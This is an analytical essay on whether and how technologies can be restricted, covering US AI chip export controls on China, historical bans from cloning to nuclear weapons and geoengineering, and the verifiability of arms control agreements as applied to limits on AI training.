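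It is harder to show that the controls caused this. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first controls on AI chips, and would have supported Huawei anyway. China's restriction of H20 imports in 2025 suggests it wanted a domestic industry enough to give up legal American chips. The controls gave that industry an argument for support and a captive market, but also denied its factories the machines they needed. Epoch AI concluded in July 2025 that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get them, because Chinese chips were expensive to make in quantity and their software was full of bugs.

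The controls may also have pushed Chinese companies to use compute more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on only 2,048 H800s, and its engineers reserved part of each chip to manage traffic over the H800's slower links. In November 2026 Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models at least about three times its size. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's focus on goals other than building the most powerful model partly to such constraints and partly to government policy.

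But American companies can adopt efficient methods too, especially when Chinese companies publish them, as DeepSeek did. A company with seven times as many chips then gets more out of all of them. DeepSeek's success is also weak evidence against controls in general, because the company bought its H800 chips legally under a badly designed rule.

The critics' strongest evidence is that the gap between American and Chinese models has not grown with the gap in compute. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported in July that Chinese advances had put American policy at a crossroads. If compute were decisive, China should be falling further behind, because its share of compute is small and shrinking.

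One explanation is that Chinese companies get much of their capability from American ones. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, December 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they get through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. The chip controls don't restrict distillation, which may keep the gap small however few chips China has. In that case the controls are working as intended, but they restrict only one of the things Chinese developers need.

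### Data that would decide between them

The most useful missing figure is how much compute Chinese companies rent. If they rent about 670,000 H100-equivalents, China has produced strong models with very little compute, which supports the critics. If they rent several million, Chinese developers had far more American compute than the controls were supposed to allow, and their success is little evidence of how a country would fare with a real chip shortage. American cloud providers could settle the question by reporting their Chinese customers' use to BIS.

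Sales of the H200 would show how good the Chinese substitutes are. If Chinese companies buy as many as they can whenever both governments allow it, Huawei's chips are not yet an adequate replacement. If they are free to buy the H200 and still choose Huawei's chips, American companies have probably lost a market for good because of the controls.

Researchers could test the claim about efficiency by comparing how much compute Chinese and American developers need to reach the same performance, before and after 2022. Because developers everywhere are getting more efficient, the controls would be a plausible cause only if Chinese developers were improving faster than American ones. The comparison would also have to exclude gains from distillation.

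The new rule on remote access is the closest thing to an experiment. After February 2027, it should slow companies that depended on overseas data centres but not those with plenty of chips at home. If Moonshot's releases start to come a year apart while its better-supplied Chinese rivals keep to their old schedules, a shortage of compute would be the likely reason, because the American measures against distillation affect all of these companies.

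## Is it easier to stop a technology from being invented or from spreading?

The restrictions on cloning, weapons, CFCs and exports applied at different stages. The table lists the stage and outcome of each restriction, with a judgment of whether it has held.

| Case | Stage restricted | Did it happen? | Who, and how often? | How much delay? | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Development | No confirmed birth | Two groups claimed to have tried | Almost 30 years so far, mostly because cloning is dangerous | Yes |
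| Gene-edited babies | Development | Yes | One team, three children | Little | Yes, they stayed rare |
| Chemical weapons | All stages | Yes | Syria repeatedly, a few others for assassination, tear gas in Ukraine | None, since armies already had them | Partly |
| Biological weapons | All stages | Yes | The Soviet Union, with tens of thousands of staff | None for the Soviet Union | Not for development; so far for use |
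| CFCs | Production and trade | Yes | Smugglers in the 1990s, Chinese foam makers after 2012 | None, since CFCs were already everywhere | Yes, they became rare |
| Nuclear weapons | Proliferation | Yes | Four new states since 1970 | Decades for some buyers | Yes, they stayed rare |
| Machines for the Soviet bloc | Proliferation | Yes | Soviet agents obtained thousands of items | Probably some years | Partly |
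| Strong encryption | Proliferation | Yes | Anyone with an internet connection | Several years in ordinary products | Only for a while |
| AI chips for China | Proliferation | Yes | Smugglers, on a large scale | Chinese models are months behind | Too early to say |

Both kinds of restriction have succeeded in some cases and failed in others. Nine cases are too few to compare success rates, and they differ in much more than the stage at which the technology was restricted. Demand also differed, as hardly anyone wants a cloned child, while by 2000 every online shop needed encryption. A "yes" in the last column does not mean that the rule caused the outcome.

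### Two opposite answers

Jeffrey Heninger, who has written case studies of restrained technologies for the research group AI Impacts, argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation. Inventing something takes skilled people, money, the prospect of profit and a culture that encourages new things, and in most industries these come together in only one or a few cities. If regulation breaks up such a cluster, the work usually does not move to another country. Once a technology exists, a country that could never have invented it can copy the design, knowing that the effort will be worthwhile. By his count, about ten countries have nuclear weapons, but only the United States and France developed them independently.

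That count supports the claim that copying is easier than inventing. It is weaker evidence that nobody can stop copying, because dozens of countries could have copied the bomb and only about eight did.

Emery-Xu and colleagues nearly reach the opposite conclusion for technologies that matter in war. They find a strong precedent for only one kind of international agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under such an agreement, a few powers keep the technology, accept some norms about using it, deny it to everyone else and share its civilian benefits as compensation. They know of no clear case in which major powers gave up developing a powerful weapon they could not replace with another.

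One explanation for why a technology's spread is easier to stop than its invention is that great powers prefer agreements that preserve their lead and won't leave them at a decisive disadvantage if somebody cheats. A ban on development meets neither condition, because it binds the leaders themselves and a single cheat could overtake them. Export controls are also simpler to set up, since the countries they target don't have to consent.

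Non-proliferation can also fail. Excluded countries want the technology and companies want to sell it to them, and both push harder as the original threat fades. This is how the strict CoCom became the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Russia now blocks many updates to the arrangement's lists, so Emery-Xu and colleagues seem generous in saying that Wassenaar is generally regarded as very successful. Great powers also tend to make exceptions for their allies. In the 1980s, the United States tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

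### Three treaties among great powers

The Biological Weapons Convention is consistent with the claim about substitutes, because the great powers agreed not to develop a whole class of weapon that they thought they could do without. British analysts judged that germ weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb", and governments also saw them as the weapon of mass destruction that poor states could afford. The nuclear powers therefore gave up little by accepting a ban, and it protected their lead.

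But the Soviet Union broke the ban even though it had plenty of megaton bombs, so having a substitute seems to explain why governments sign a ban better than whether they obey it.

The Outer Space Treaty is a weaker counterexample, since it does not restrict development. An orbiting bomb was also a poor weapon because it passes over its target only at certain times, whereas a missile can be launched at any moment and arrive in half an hour. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile that could send a warhead partway around the Earth and bring it down before it completed an orbit. The American government accepted that this did not break the treaty.

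The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is the hardest of the three cases for Emery-Xu and colleagues. They describe it as a limit on deployment, and it did limit each side to a small number of interceptors at fixed sites. But it also forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to develop or test defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. This restriction on development bound the two strongest powers for thirty years.

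Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that missile defences of the time would not have changed the strategic balance, and that the United States withdrew once such defences began to look viable. The 2002 withdrawal fits that account. But the argument risks being circular, because one can always infer a weapon's usefulness from whether the ban on it collapsed. It is safest where it rests on what officials thought at the time, as it does for biological weapons.

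Great powers have also rarely tried to agree on anything stronger. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed giving up most or all of their nuclear weapons. The talks broke down over a restriction on development. Gorbachev wanted American work on space-based missile defence confined to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused.

The claim therefore holds, except that great powers have accepted limits on developing weapons they did not expect to need soon. Such limits can last for decades. None of these treaties shows a great power giving up something it believed would decide a war.

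### Nuclear power

Much of Heninger's evidence comes from civilian technologies. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), his case study of nuclear power, finds that by 2023 the United States had completed only two reactors whose construction began after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Congress never banned new reactors, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

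The study estimates that if a fifth of American electricity came from nuclear plants instead of coal, the country would save about $16 billion a year and avoid roughly 20,000 early deaths from air pollution. The estimate depends on the disputed assumption that looser rules would make nuclear power much cheaper than coal, but even a fraction of these benefits would be a lot to give up.

Regulators have little reason to count what is lost when they turn down a good technology. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa's summary of the case studies for AI Impacts, points out that people blame regulators for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for rejecting something good.

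American nuclear regulation is good evidence that ordinary rules can stop an industry without a police state or a world government, but poor evidence about stopping invention, because reactors already existed. The rules limited how many more reactors companies could build, which makes them a restriction on diffusion by the definition used here. They also applied only in the United States. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, and China has many under construction.

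Heninger's stronger point is that innovation slowed everywhere, since countries that still build reactors mostly use designs from before 1970. That is broadly right, but in 2023 China put into commercial service a gas-cooled reactor that uses balls of fuel. Germany had run a small reactor of that type from the 1960s to the 1980s, then abandoned it. The work did eventually move abroad, but it took decades.

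Demand for nuclear power was also easy to redirect, because coal and gas plants make the same electricity.

### Geoengineering

Geoengineering is a better test of Heninger's claim because opponents stopped it at the research stage. The most discussed method is spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. A companion study, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

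Until 2006 climate scientists treated publishing on solar geoengineering as taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published one. By 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. Outdoor experiments remained blocked because most climate scientists opposed them, funders followed the scientists, and environmental groups campaigned against the few that researchers proposed. Two teams planned stratospheric experiments after 2010, but neither went ahead.

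The scientists' disapproval was enough to do this without a treaty or law. It then reinforced itself, because opponents of experiments argued that nobody had shown the method to be safe, which nobody could do without experiments. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, complains that six decades after the first papers, nobody knows whether the world could ever use the method responsibly.

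The taboo has since weakened as warming has become harder to limit. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for such research. Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* that the start-up hopes to sell to governments. Lazard (2026) writes in *Planetary Power* that states and companies are increasingly pursuing the technology for strategic advantage.

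Recent laws against geoengineering are a poor guide to what works. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned it, and legislators in 29 states introduced 70 such bills in the latest session, of which one passed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* compares Florida's ban to banning rocks from floating, because the state presents it as a success although nobody was doing what it bans.

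A norm among a small group of scientists held back the research for about thirty years, so restricting development succeeded in this case. That success seems to have depended on nobody badly needing the technology. If a large country decides that it needs it, the scientists' opinion will probably matter much less.

### Building less means learning less

Limiting deployment can also slow development. Manufacturers usually get better at making a thing by making it, so its cost tends to fall by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. AI Impacts finds that nuclear power followed this pattern at first, until regulation and public opposition cut the number of new plants.

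Suppose the cost of a new type of plant falls by 20% each time the number built doubles, roughly the historical rate for solar panels, and the tenth plant costs $5 billion. The *n*th plant then costs 5 × (*n*/10)^−0.32 billion dollars.

| Plants built so far | Cost of one plant |
|---|---|
| 10 | $5.0 billion |
| 20 | $4.0 billion |
| 40 | $3.2 billion |
| 80 | $2.6 billion |
| 160 | $2.0 billion |

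Suppose a gas plant with the same output costs $3 billion over its life. Without restrictions, the new type becomes cheaper than gas at about the 49th plant and needs no support after that. If regulators allow only ten more plants, the industry stops at 20, when each new plant still costs $4 billion, a third more than gas. Buyers then choose gas on their own. Even if regulators lift the limit ten years later, somebody has to pay for nearly 30 more plants at a loss before the new type can compete.

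In this example, the technology stayed immature even though nobody restricted research. This helps explain how a modest restriction can have a lasting effect, and why it works best early, before the technology becomes cheaper than the alternatives.

Restricting a technology's use slows its improvement only if nobody can learn the same lessons elsewhere. Cloners practise on horses and dogs, and companies that edit patients' blood cells improve tools that would also work on embryos, so bans on pregnancies from cloned or edited human embryos don't prevent most of the learning. A restriction that covers only some customers may shift the learning to other suppliers. American limits on selling chips to China have sent Chinese buyers to Huawei, which now gains experience from supplying them.

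### Who obeys a ban

Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban (large and visible facilities, low demand or a single authority) are the same whether the ban targets invention or spread. He finds that bans tend to fail if people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to watch, if the incentives to get it are strong, and if many regulators, developers or customers are involved.

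Nuclear weapons require large facilities, since enriching uranium takes thousands of centrifuges. One Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest chips, which comes close to a single point of control. Encryption in the 1990s met none of the conditions for success. Since any one condition may be enough, it is easy to explain a success after the fact. The list is more useful as a warning about technologies that meet none of the conditions. Sandberg adds that none of the bans he examined was watertight.

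He also finds that bans affect research and commerce more than the technologies themselves. Researchers mostly work in the open, for institutions that follow the law, and they depend on others for money and prestige. Companies avoid lawsuits and uncertain rules, while criminals have already accepted the risk. Decades of drug prohibition, for example, have drastically reduced scientific research on recreational drugs but left the drugs widely available. American law had more success with online gambling from 2006, when Congress barred banks and card companies from processing the payments instead of pursuing the gamblers.

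*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on the same point in proposing to restrict AI research: "Most researchers want to be law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". Two of its precedents are the guidelines that forbade the riskiest recombinant DNA experiments and the American rules that treated encryption as a munition until 1996. The DNA guidelines are a fair precedent, but the encryption rules are not, because they restricted exports and academics went on making discoveries throughout.

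Heninger's claim and that of Emery-Xu and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. In Heninger's cases, it was mostly scientists, companies and hospital ethics boards that held back. They respond to disapproval, funding and lawsuits, and stopping them early is easier than recalling a product that millions of people use. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine cases involving the leaders of great powers, who can pay scientists, protect them from prosecution and keep their work secret, as Soviet leaders did for Biopreparat.

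Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that professional norms can work, but expect them to fail when a technology would make its inventor very rich or shift the balance of power. Restricting a technology's invention is therefore probably easier than restricting its spread if no powerful government wants it and it would earn its inventor little. If a great power does want it, the only restrictions with a good record are those that power imposes on others.

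### The cases nobody counts

All of this rests on a list of cases that may be biased. Maas argues in a Verfassungsblog essay that people forget weapons that nobody built. If he is right, the list undercounts restraint. His examples include Edward Teller's plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan to put missile interceptors in orbit.

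Critics reply that many of these technologies were useless. Teller's bomb would have been too heavy for any missile and far larger than any target needed, and both superpowers found that several smaller warheads did more damage. Maas also lists Project Westford, a plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The United States did launch the needles in 1963, then lost interest largely because communications satellites worked better. Brilliant Pebbles is a harder case. Maas mentions risk and treaty commitments as reasons the United States gave up such projects, but the government cancelled this one in 1993, when the Soviet Union had gone and the defence budget was shrinking.

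Maas concedes that officials sometimes dropped a technology because they thought it unworkable or redundant, but he is probably right that some cases involved real concern about risk. Settling the matter would require records of what officials believed when they decided.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, makes a similar concession about weapons. She lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as valuable technologies that people have restrained, then adds that perhaps they aren't useful. Some of her other examples are hard to dismiss as useless. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

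A technology's value to the world can also overstate how tempted any one actor is to pursue it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the world forgoes trillions of dollars a year by not pursuing geoengineering. But the geoengineering case study estimates that a large country acting alone would gain around $10 billion a year, which is hundreds of times less. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who would capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

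AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody had a reason to pursue a technology and did not, so it can show that restraint is possible but not how often it works. Secrecy also biases the record towards restraint. The world learned of Biopreparat because a scientist defected, and there may be other unrevealed breaches.

A fairer test would start with every technology that scientists or governments seriously proposed to restrict in, say, 1950 to 1990. A researcher could note what experts then thought each one was worth and follow what happened to it. The list would include proposals that failed as well as those that succeeded, and the estimates of value would predate the outcome. It would still miss technologies that people abandoned so early that nobody proposed restricting them.

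### The claim that technology is inevitable

Some people think that restrictions on invention can achieve nothing except delay. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, but the water gets there in the end. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. (Matthew Barnett is not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*.)

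The main evidence for the view that invention is hard to stop is that people often invent the same thing at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Spain and the Aztec empire both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies, although their populations had been separated for more than 10,000 years.

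These examples show that one inventor's restraint achieves little if others are free to continue, as GCHQ's secrecy about public-key encryption also showed. They are weaker evidence about rules that bind everyone, because no government was trying to stop Hall, Héroult, Bell or Gray.

Barnett and colleagues also discount the examples of nuclear power and cloning. They argue that nuclear power is easy to give up because other fuels do nearly the same job, and that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They think the true test is a technology with unique and immediate benefits, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them.

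Emery-Xu and colleagues make much the same argument about substitutes, and it is a good one. But nuclear weapons are an odd test of whether anyone can prevent an invention, because no rule prohibited developing them when the United States did so. The later rules against spreading them worked better than most people expected. Only ten countries have built the most powerful weapon in history, and if overwhelming military advantage always defeated restrictions, many more would have built it.

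In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that the theory is unfalsifiable. Any technology that arrives can be called inevitable, and any that doesn't can be said to have offered no decisive advantage or to be still on its way. He cites ancient Mexico, where people put wheels on toys but never on carts, although they built good roads. He also notes that the argument narrows from nearly all technologies to those with quick and overwhelming benefits.

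Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for decades until it could compete with coal. This shows that people can choose to speed up a substitute, but not that they can refuse a technology that has no substitute, which is the case in dispute. Both sides also have a commercial interest in the argument. The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement for engineers, and Drago's company aims to build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

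Barnett and colleagues accept that restrictions can delay a technology, and for many purposes a delay is enough. Grace thinks people who worry about AI too often treat a temporary delay as worthless. The ban on spreading nuclear weapons may eventually fail, but it has kept most countries from getting them for more than fifty years.

The belief that a technology is inevitable also affects what governments attempt. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI (2026)*, a study of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, quotes an Nvidia executive telling senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". Legislators who assume that a pause will not happen have no reason to draft one, and the lack of a pause then looks like further evidence that one was impossible.

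## Why can some restrictions be checked and others not?

Governments that want a restriction may still refuse it if they cannot tell whether others are obeying it. American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but nobody outside the Soviet Union could see what the Biopreparat laboratories were making. Whether a restriction can be checked depends partly on the technology and partly on what else an inspector would learn by looking at it.

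### Openness and security

Two rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing to stay equally strong with fewer weapons, yet they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) calls this explanation incomplete, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. The paper argues that states refuse because inspectors would also learn other things, such as where a base's defences are weak. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by using the information in a war or an arms race than by keeping the deal.

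A simplified version of their model shows how these requirements can conflict. State B has promised state A not to build a weapon, and inspections would catch B with probability *p* if it broke the promise. B gains *G* if it gets the weapon undetected and loses *L* if A catches it, so it keeps its promise only if *pL* ≥ (1 − *p*)*G*. The deal is worth *V* to A. The military secrets A picks up along the way are worth *Ep*, since closer inspection reveals more, and A keeps the deal only if *Ep* ≤ *V*. Both states therefore keep it only if

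*G* / (*G* + *L*) ≤ *p* ≤ *V* / *E*

If the left side is larger than the right, no level of inspection works. In these invented examples, *L* is always 40 and *V* is always 50.

| Situation | *G* | *E* | Lowest *p* that deters B | Highest *p* that is safe for B | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful weapon, made on a base full of other secrets | 60 | 100 | 60% | 50% | No |
| Same weapon, made at an isolated factory | 60 | 60 | 60% | 83% | Yes |
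| Less useful weapon, made on the base full of secrets | 20 | 100 | 33% | 50% | Yes |

In the first row, a 55% chance of detection would be too low to deter B but already high enough to tempt A. If A's satellites alone could catch B 60% of the time, no inspector would need to enter the base, and the deal would work.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a powerful weapon is hard to restrict only because deterring cheating takes closer inspection, which reveals more than whether a state is complying. If inspections revealed nothing else (*E* = 0), the two states could always find a deal, however powerful the weapon. But the model assumes that each side knows what the weapon, the deal and a war would be worth to the other, which real governments have to guess.

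### Three historical tests

Coe and Vaynman tested their account on three rivalries that make up almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors anyway, nearly always at places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office had the job of hiding the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating if the inspectors' governments want to overthrow it. American hostility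 to Saddam also makes Iraq an imperfect test of inspections, because the United States might have rejected a deal that left him in power even if inspections had been perfect.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could track its construction, and the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from airliners to bombers, and France would not accept limits on land and air forces without inspections. Britain refused to allow inspections, partly because they would have revealed how far its military stocks had run down. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

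In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could watch from outside. The medium-range missiles of the 1980s were too small and mobile for that. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. For the 1987 treaty, they devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In the notation above, *E* fell partly because of the sensor and partly because politicians changed their minds.

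In talks on banning nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to visit suspicious sites. It proposed 20 visits a year in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963, while the Soviet Union offered two or three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev called anything more than three spying, and in July 1963 he withdrew the Soviet offer, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

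Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that three and seven were both political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not the results of technical calculation. This is a problem for Coe and Vaynman's account, since a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always complain about spying. The best evidence for their account is the warship and missile cases, because the rivals stayed much the same while the ease of checking differed.

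### Distinguishability and integration

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) rates technologies on two features to find which ones make the conflict between openness and security severe. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's appearance, whether the military version needs its own production methods, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast an owner could convert the civilian version. *Integration* is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the economy, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper.

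When banned and permitted versions of a technology are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely to have the same chance of catching a violation. When the technology is highly integrated into a country's other military and civilian activities, each inspection reveals more about those activities. For example, an inspector checking a drone factory for armed models would learn about many other drones.

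| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Nuclear material: a deal needs close inspection, which states can tolerate |
| **Wide use** | Warships: states rely on their own intelligence or strictly limited inspections | Anti-satellite weapons: states reject nearly every deal |

The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are separate from a country's conventional forces, so inspectors learn little about its tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, though they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

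A restriction that is hard to check can become easier to check as the technology changes. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed two years later. By the early 1970s space rockets had become larger and most military missiles sat in silos, so the two were easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe give this as one reason the missile talks of the 1970s succeeded, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Both changes probably helped, but nobody can say how much each contributed.

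Limits on anti-satellite weapons became harder to verify as satellites grew more numerous and complex. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban would expose too much about American forces. The two countries signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while the first satellite talks were making no progress, so the end of détente does not fully explain the failure.

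### Twenty-four weapon technologies

To test the scheme, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, from firearms to cyber weapons. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out components, supporting equipment and production methods. This gave 24 technologies, which they split into 29 episodes because some had changed over time. They used a fixed set of codebook questions to score both features of each episode as high or low, and recorded whether states had agreed on limits.

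*Dual Use Deception* lists five episodes in which a technology was widely integrated and its military uses were hard to distinguish from its civilian ones: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. States reached agreements in 21 of the other 24 episodes, although victors in war imposed three of these. The paper rates 23 episodes as strong support for its theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral.

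None of the five cases counted against the hypothesis, but five is a very small number, and nobody seems to have tried seriously to ban motor vehicles. The predictions are also loose. The nuclear agreements and the failed missile talks of the 1960s both count as strong support, because the hypothesis allows that states will sometimes find a way to detect cheating and sometimes not.

The coders also knew how each case had turned out. In the online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores: military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and use is narrow in the military and wide among civilians. Yet they put chemistry in the same cell as nuclear material and biotechnology in the same cell as anti-satellite weapons. They explain that the biotechnology industry had more to lose from inspections, which is plausible, but the scores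 alone would not have predicted the different placements. A better test would use coders who had not heard of the theory and worked only from documents written before each negotiation.

The data set measures whether states signed an agreement, even if they later broke it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. The appendix's quick coding of the excluded technologies puts semiconductors and powerful computers among the hardest to control and lists no international agreement to limit them. But CoCom restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc for decades without inspectors in Moscow. Export controls largely avoid the conflict between openness and security because each government polices its own exporters.

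### Chemical plants, laboratories, CFC factories and clinics

The same two questions apply to civilian technologies, where the issue is whether an inspector can tell forbidden use from permitted use. This is difficult at chemical plants. Sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical, are both clear, colourless liquids, and much of the equipment can make either weapons or ordinary products. Inspections were still acceptable because the industry was used to government inspectors at home and had few secrets left that would help a competitor. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets companies lock away data and cover sensitive equipment during a visit.

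It is just as hard to tell what a biological laboratory is for, since a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon. The industry was young and its research was valuable, so companies fought inspections. Inspecting a laboratory that works on defences against germ weapons could also teach an enemy how to get around those defences.

CFC factories are much easier to check, because the gas has no natural source and, as the CFC-11 case showed, distant monitoring stations can detect it. Countries therefore did not need to open their plants to one another, and few would have had military secrets there anyway. The Montreal Protocol's exemptions for recycled gas and feedstock made checking harder, because exceptions to a rule can make banned and permitted goods indistinguishable.

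In fertility clinics, forbidden procedures look almost exactly like permitted ones. An embryologist can inject gene-editing molecules with the same kind of needle she uses to inject sperm, and transferring an edited or cloned embryo looks like any other transfer. Inspections would not reveal military secrets to a rival, since clinics hold none and each government inspects its own. The obstacles are cost and patients' privacy. A DNA test could identify a cloned child, whose DNA would match an older person's, or an edited child, who could carry a sequence that neither parent has. But someone would have to suspect the family first or test every IVF baby to find a few violations.

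### Why development is harder to check

A ban on development usually needs very close inspection, because a state that secretly builds the first weapon of its kind gains a great deal. Coe and Vaynman note that holding a country to 100 nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, since a few hidden weapons matter less when it already has 100. Early work is also hard to inspect because it needs only a small team and ordinary equipment, so outsiders rarely notice it, and because it takes place in the laboratories that hold the newest secrets. Production is easier to notice because it needs buildings, raw materials and staff. Deployment is often visible, and use in war is hard to hide, so the Geneva Protocol could operate without inspectors.

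Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on behaviour instead of possession for technologies that are widely integrated and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. The drawback is that states can respond only after the damage is done.

Some weapons remain hard to check after they are deployed. A deployed cyber weapon is as hard to detect as one still in a laboratory, and the mobile missiles of the 1980s could be driven away at night. Some steps of development, however, are easy to see. Producing the material for a nuclear bomb is slow and requires a few large plants. Turning it into a weapon is a small job that a state could do on many military bases and pass off as testing ordinary explosives. The 2015 deal with Iran therefore covered reactors and centrifuge plants closely, but not the bases where such tests had reportedly taken place. Nobody can build the bomb without the material,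 so checking production is also a way to check development.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted development without inspectors because each side could monitor the other with its own satellites and other instruments. The treaty confined tests of the permitted systems to agreed ranges, which the State Department (1972) told President Nixon were in New Mexico and on a Pacific atoll for the Americans and in Kazakhstan for the Soviets. A test launch from a ship, which the treaty forbade, would have been obvious to the other side.

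The ABM Treaty allowed research and laboratory testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. In practice, its ban applied only to work outside the laboratory, where satellites could see it. Gorbachev's demand at Reykjavik also drew the line at the laboratory.

A ban on development is easiest to check when the work requires a step that is large, slow or visible from outside. Daley thinks training a leading AI model is such a step because of the chips and power it needs, while Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be about as hard to control as cyber weapons.

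## Which features of AI help or hinder limits on its development?

The largest AI training runs are hard to hide, much like battleships under construction, but smaller ones can be about as easy to hide as a biological weapons laboratory. Any limit on AI development therefore depends on where governments set the threshold and how long it can stay there. It also depends on whether governments want a limit at all, and companies and militaries want better AI much more than anyone has ever wanted human reproductive cloning.

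### How many chips, for how many days

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and some laws already use such counts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26. Both laws allow training above these thresholds but add duties, such as assessing and reporting risks.

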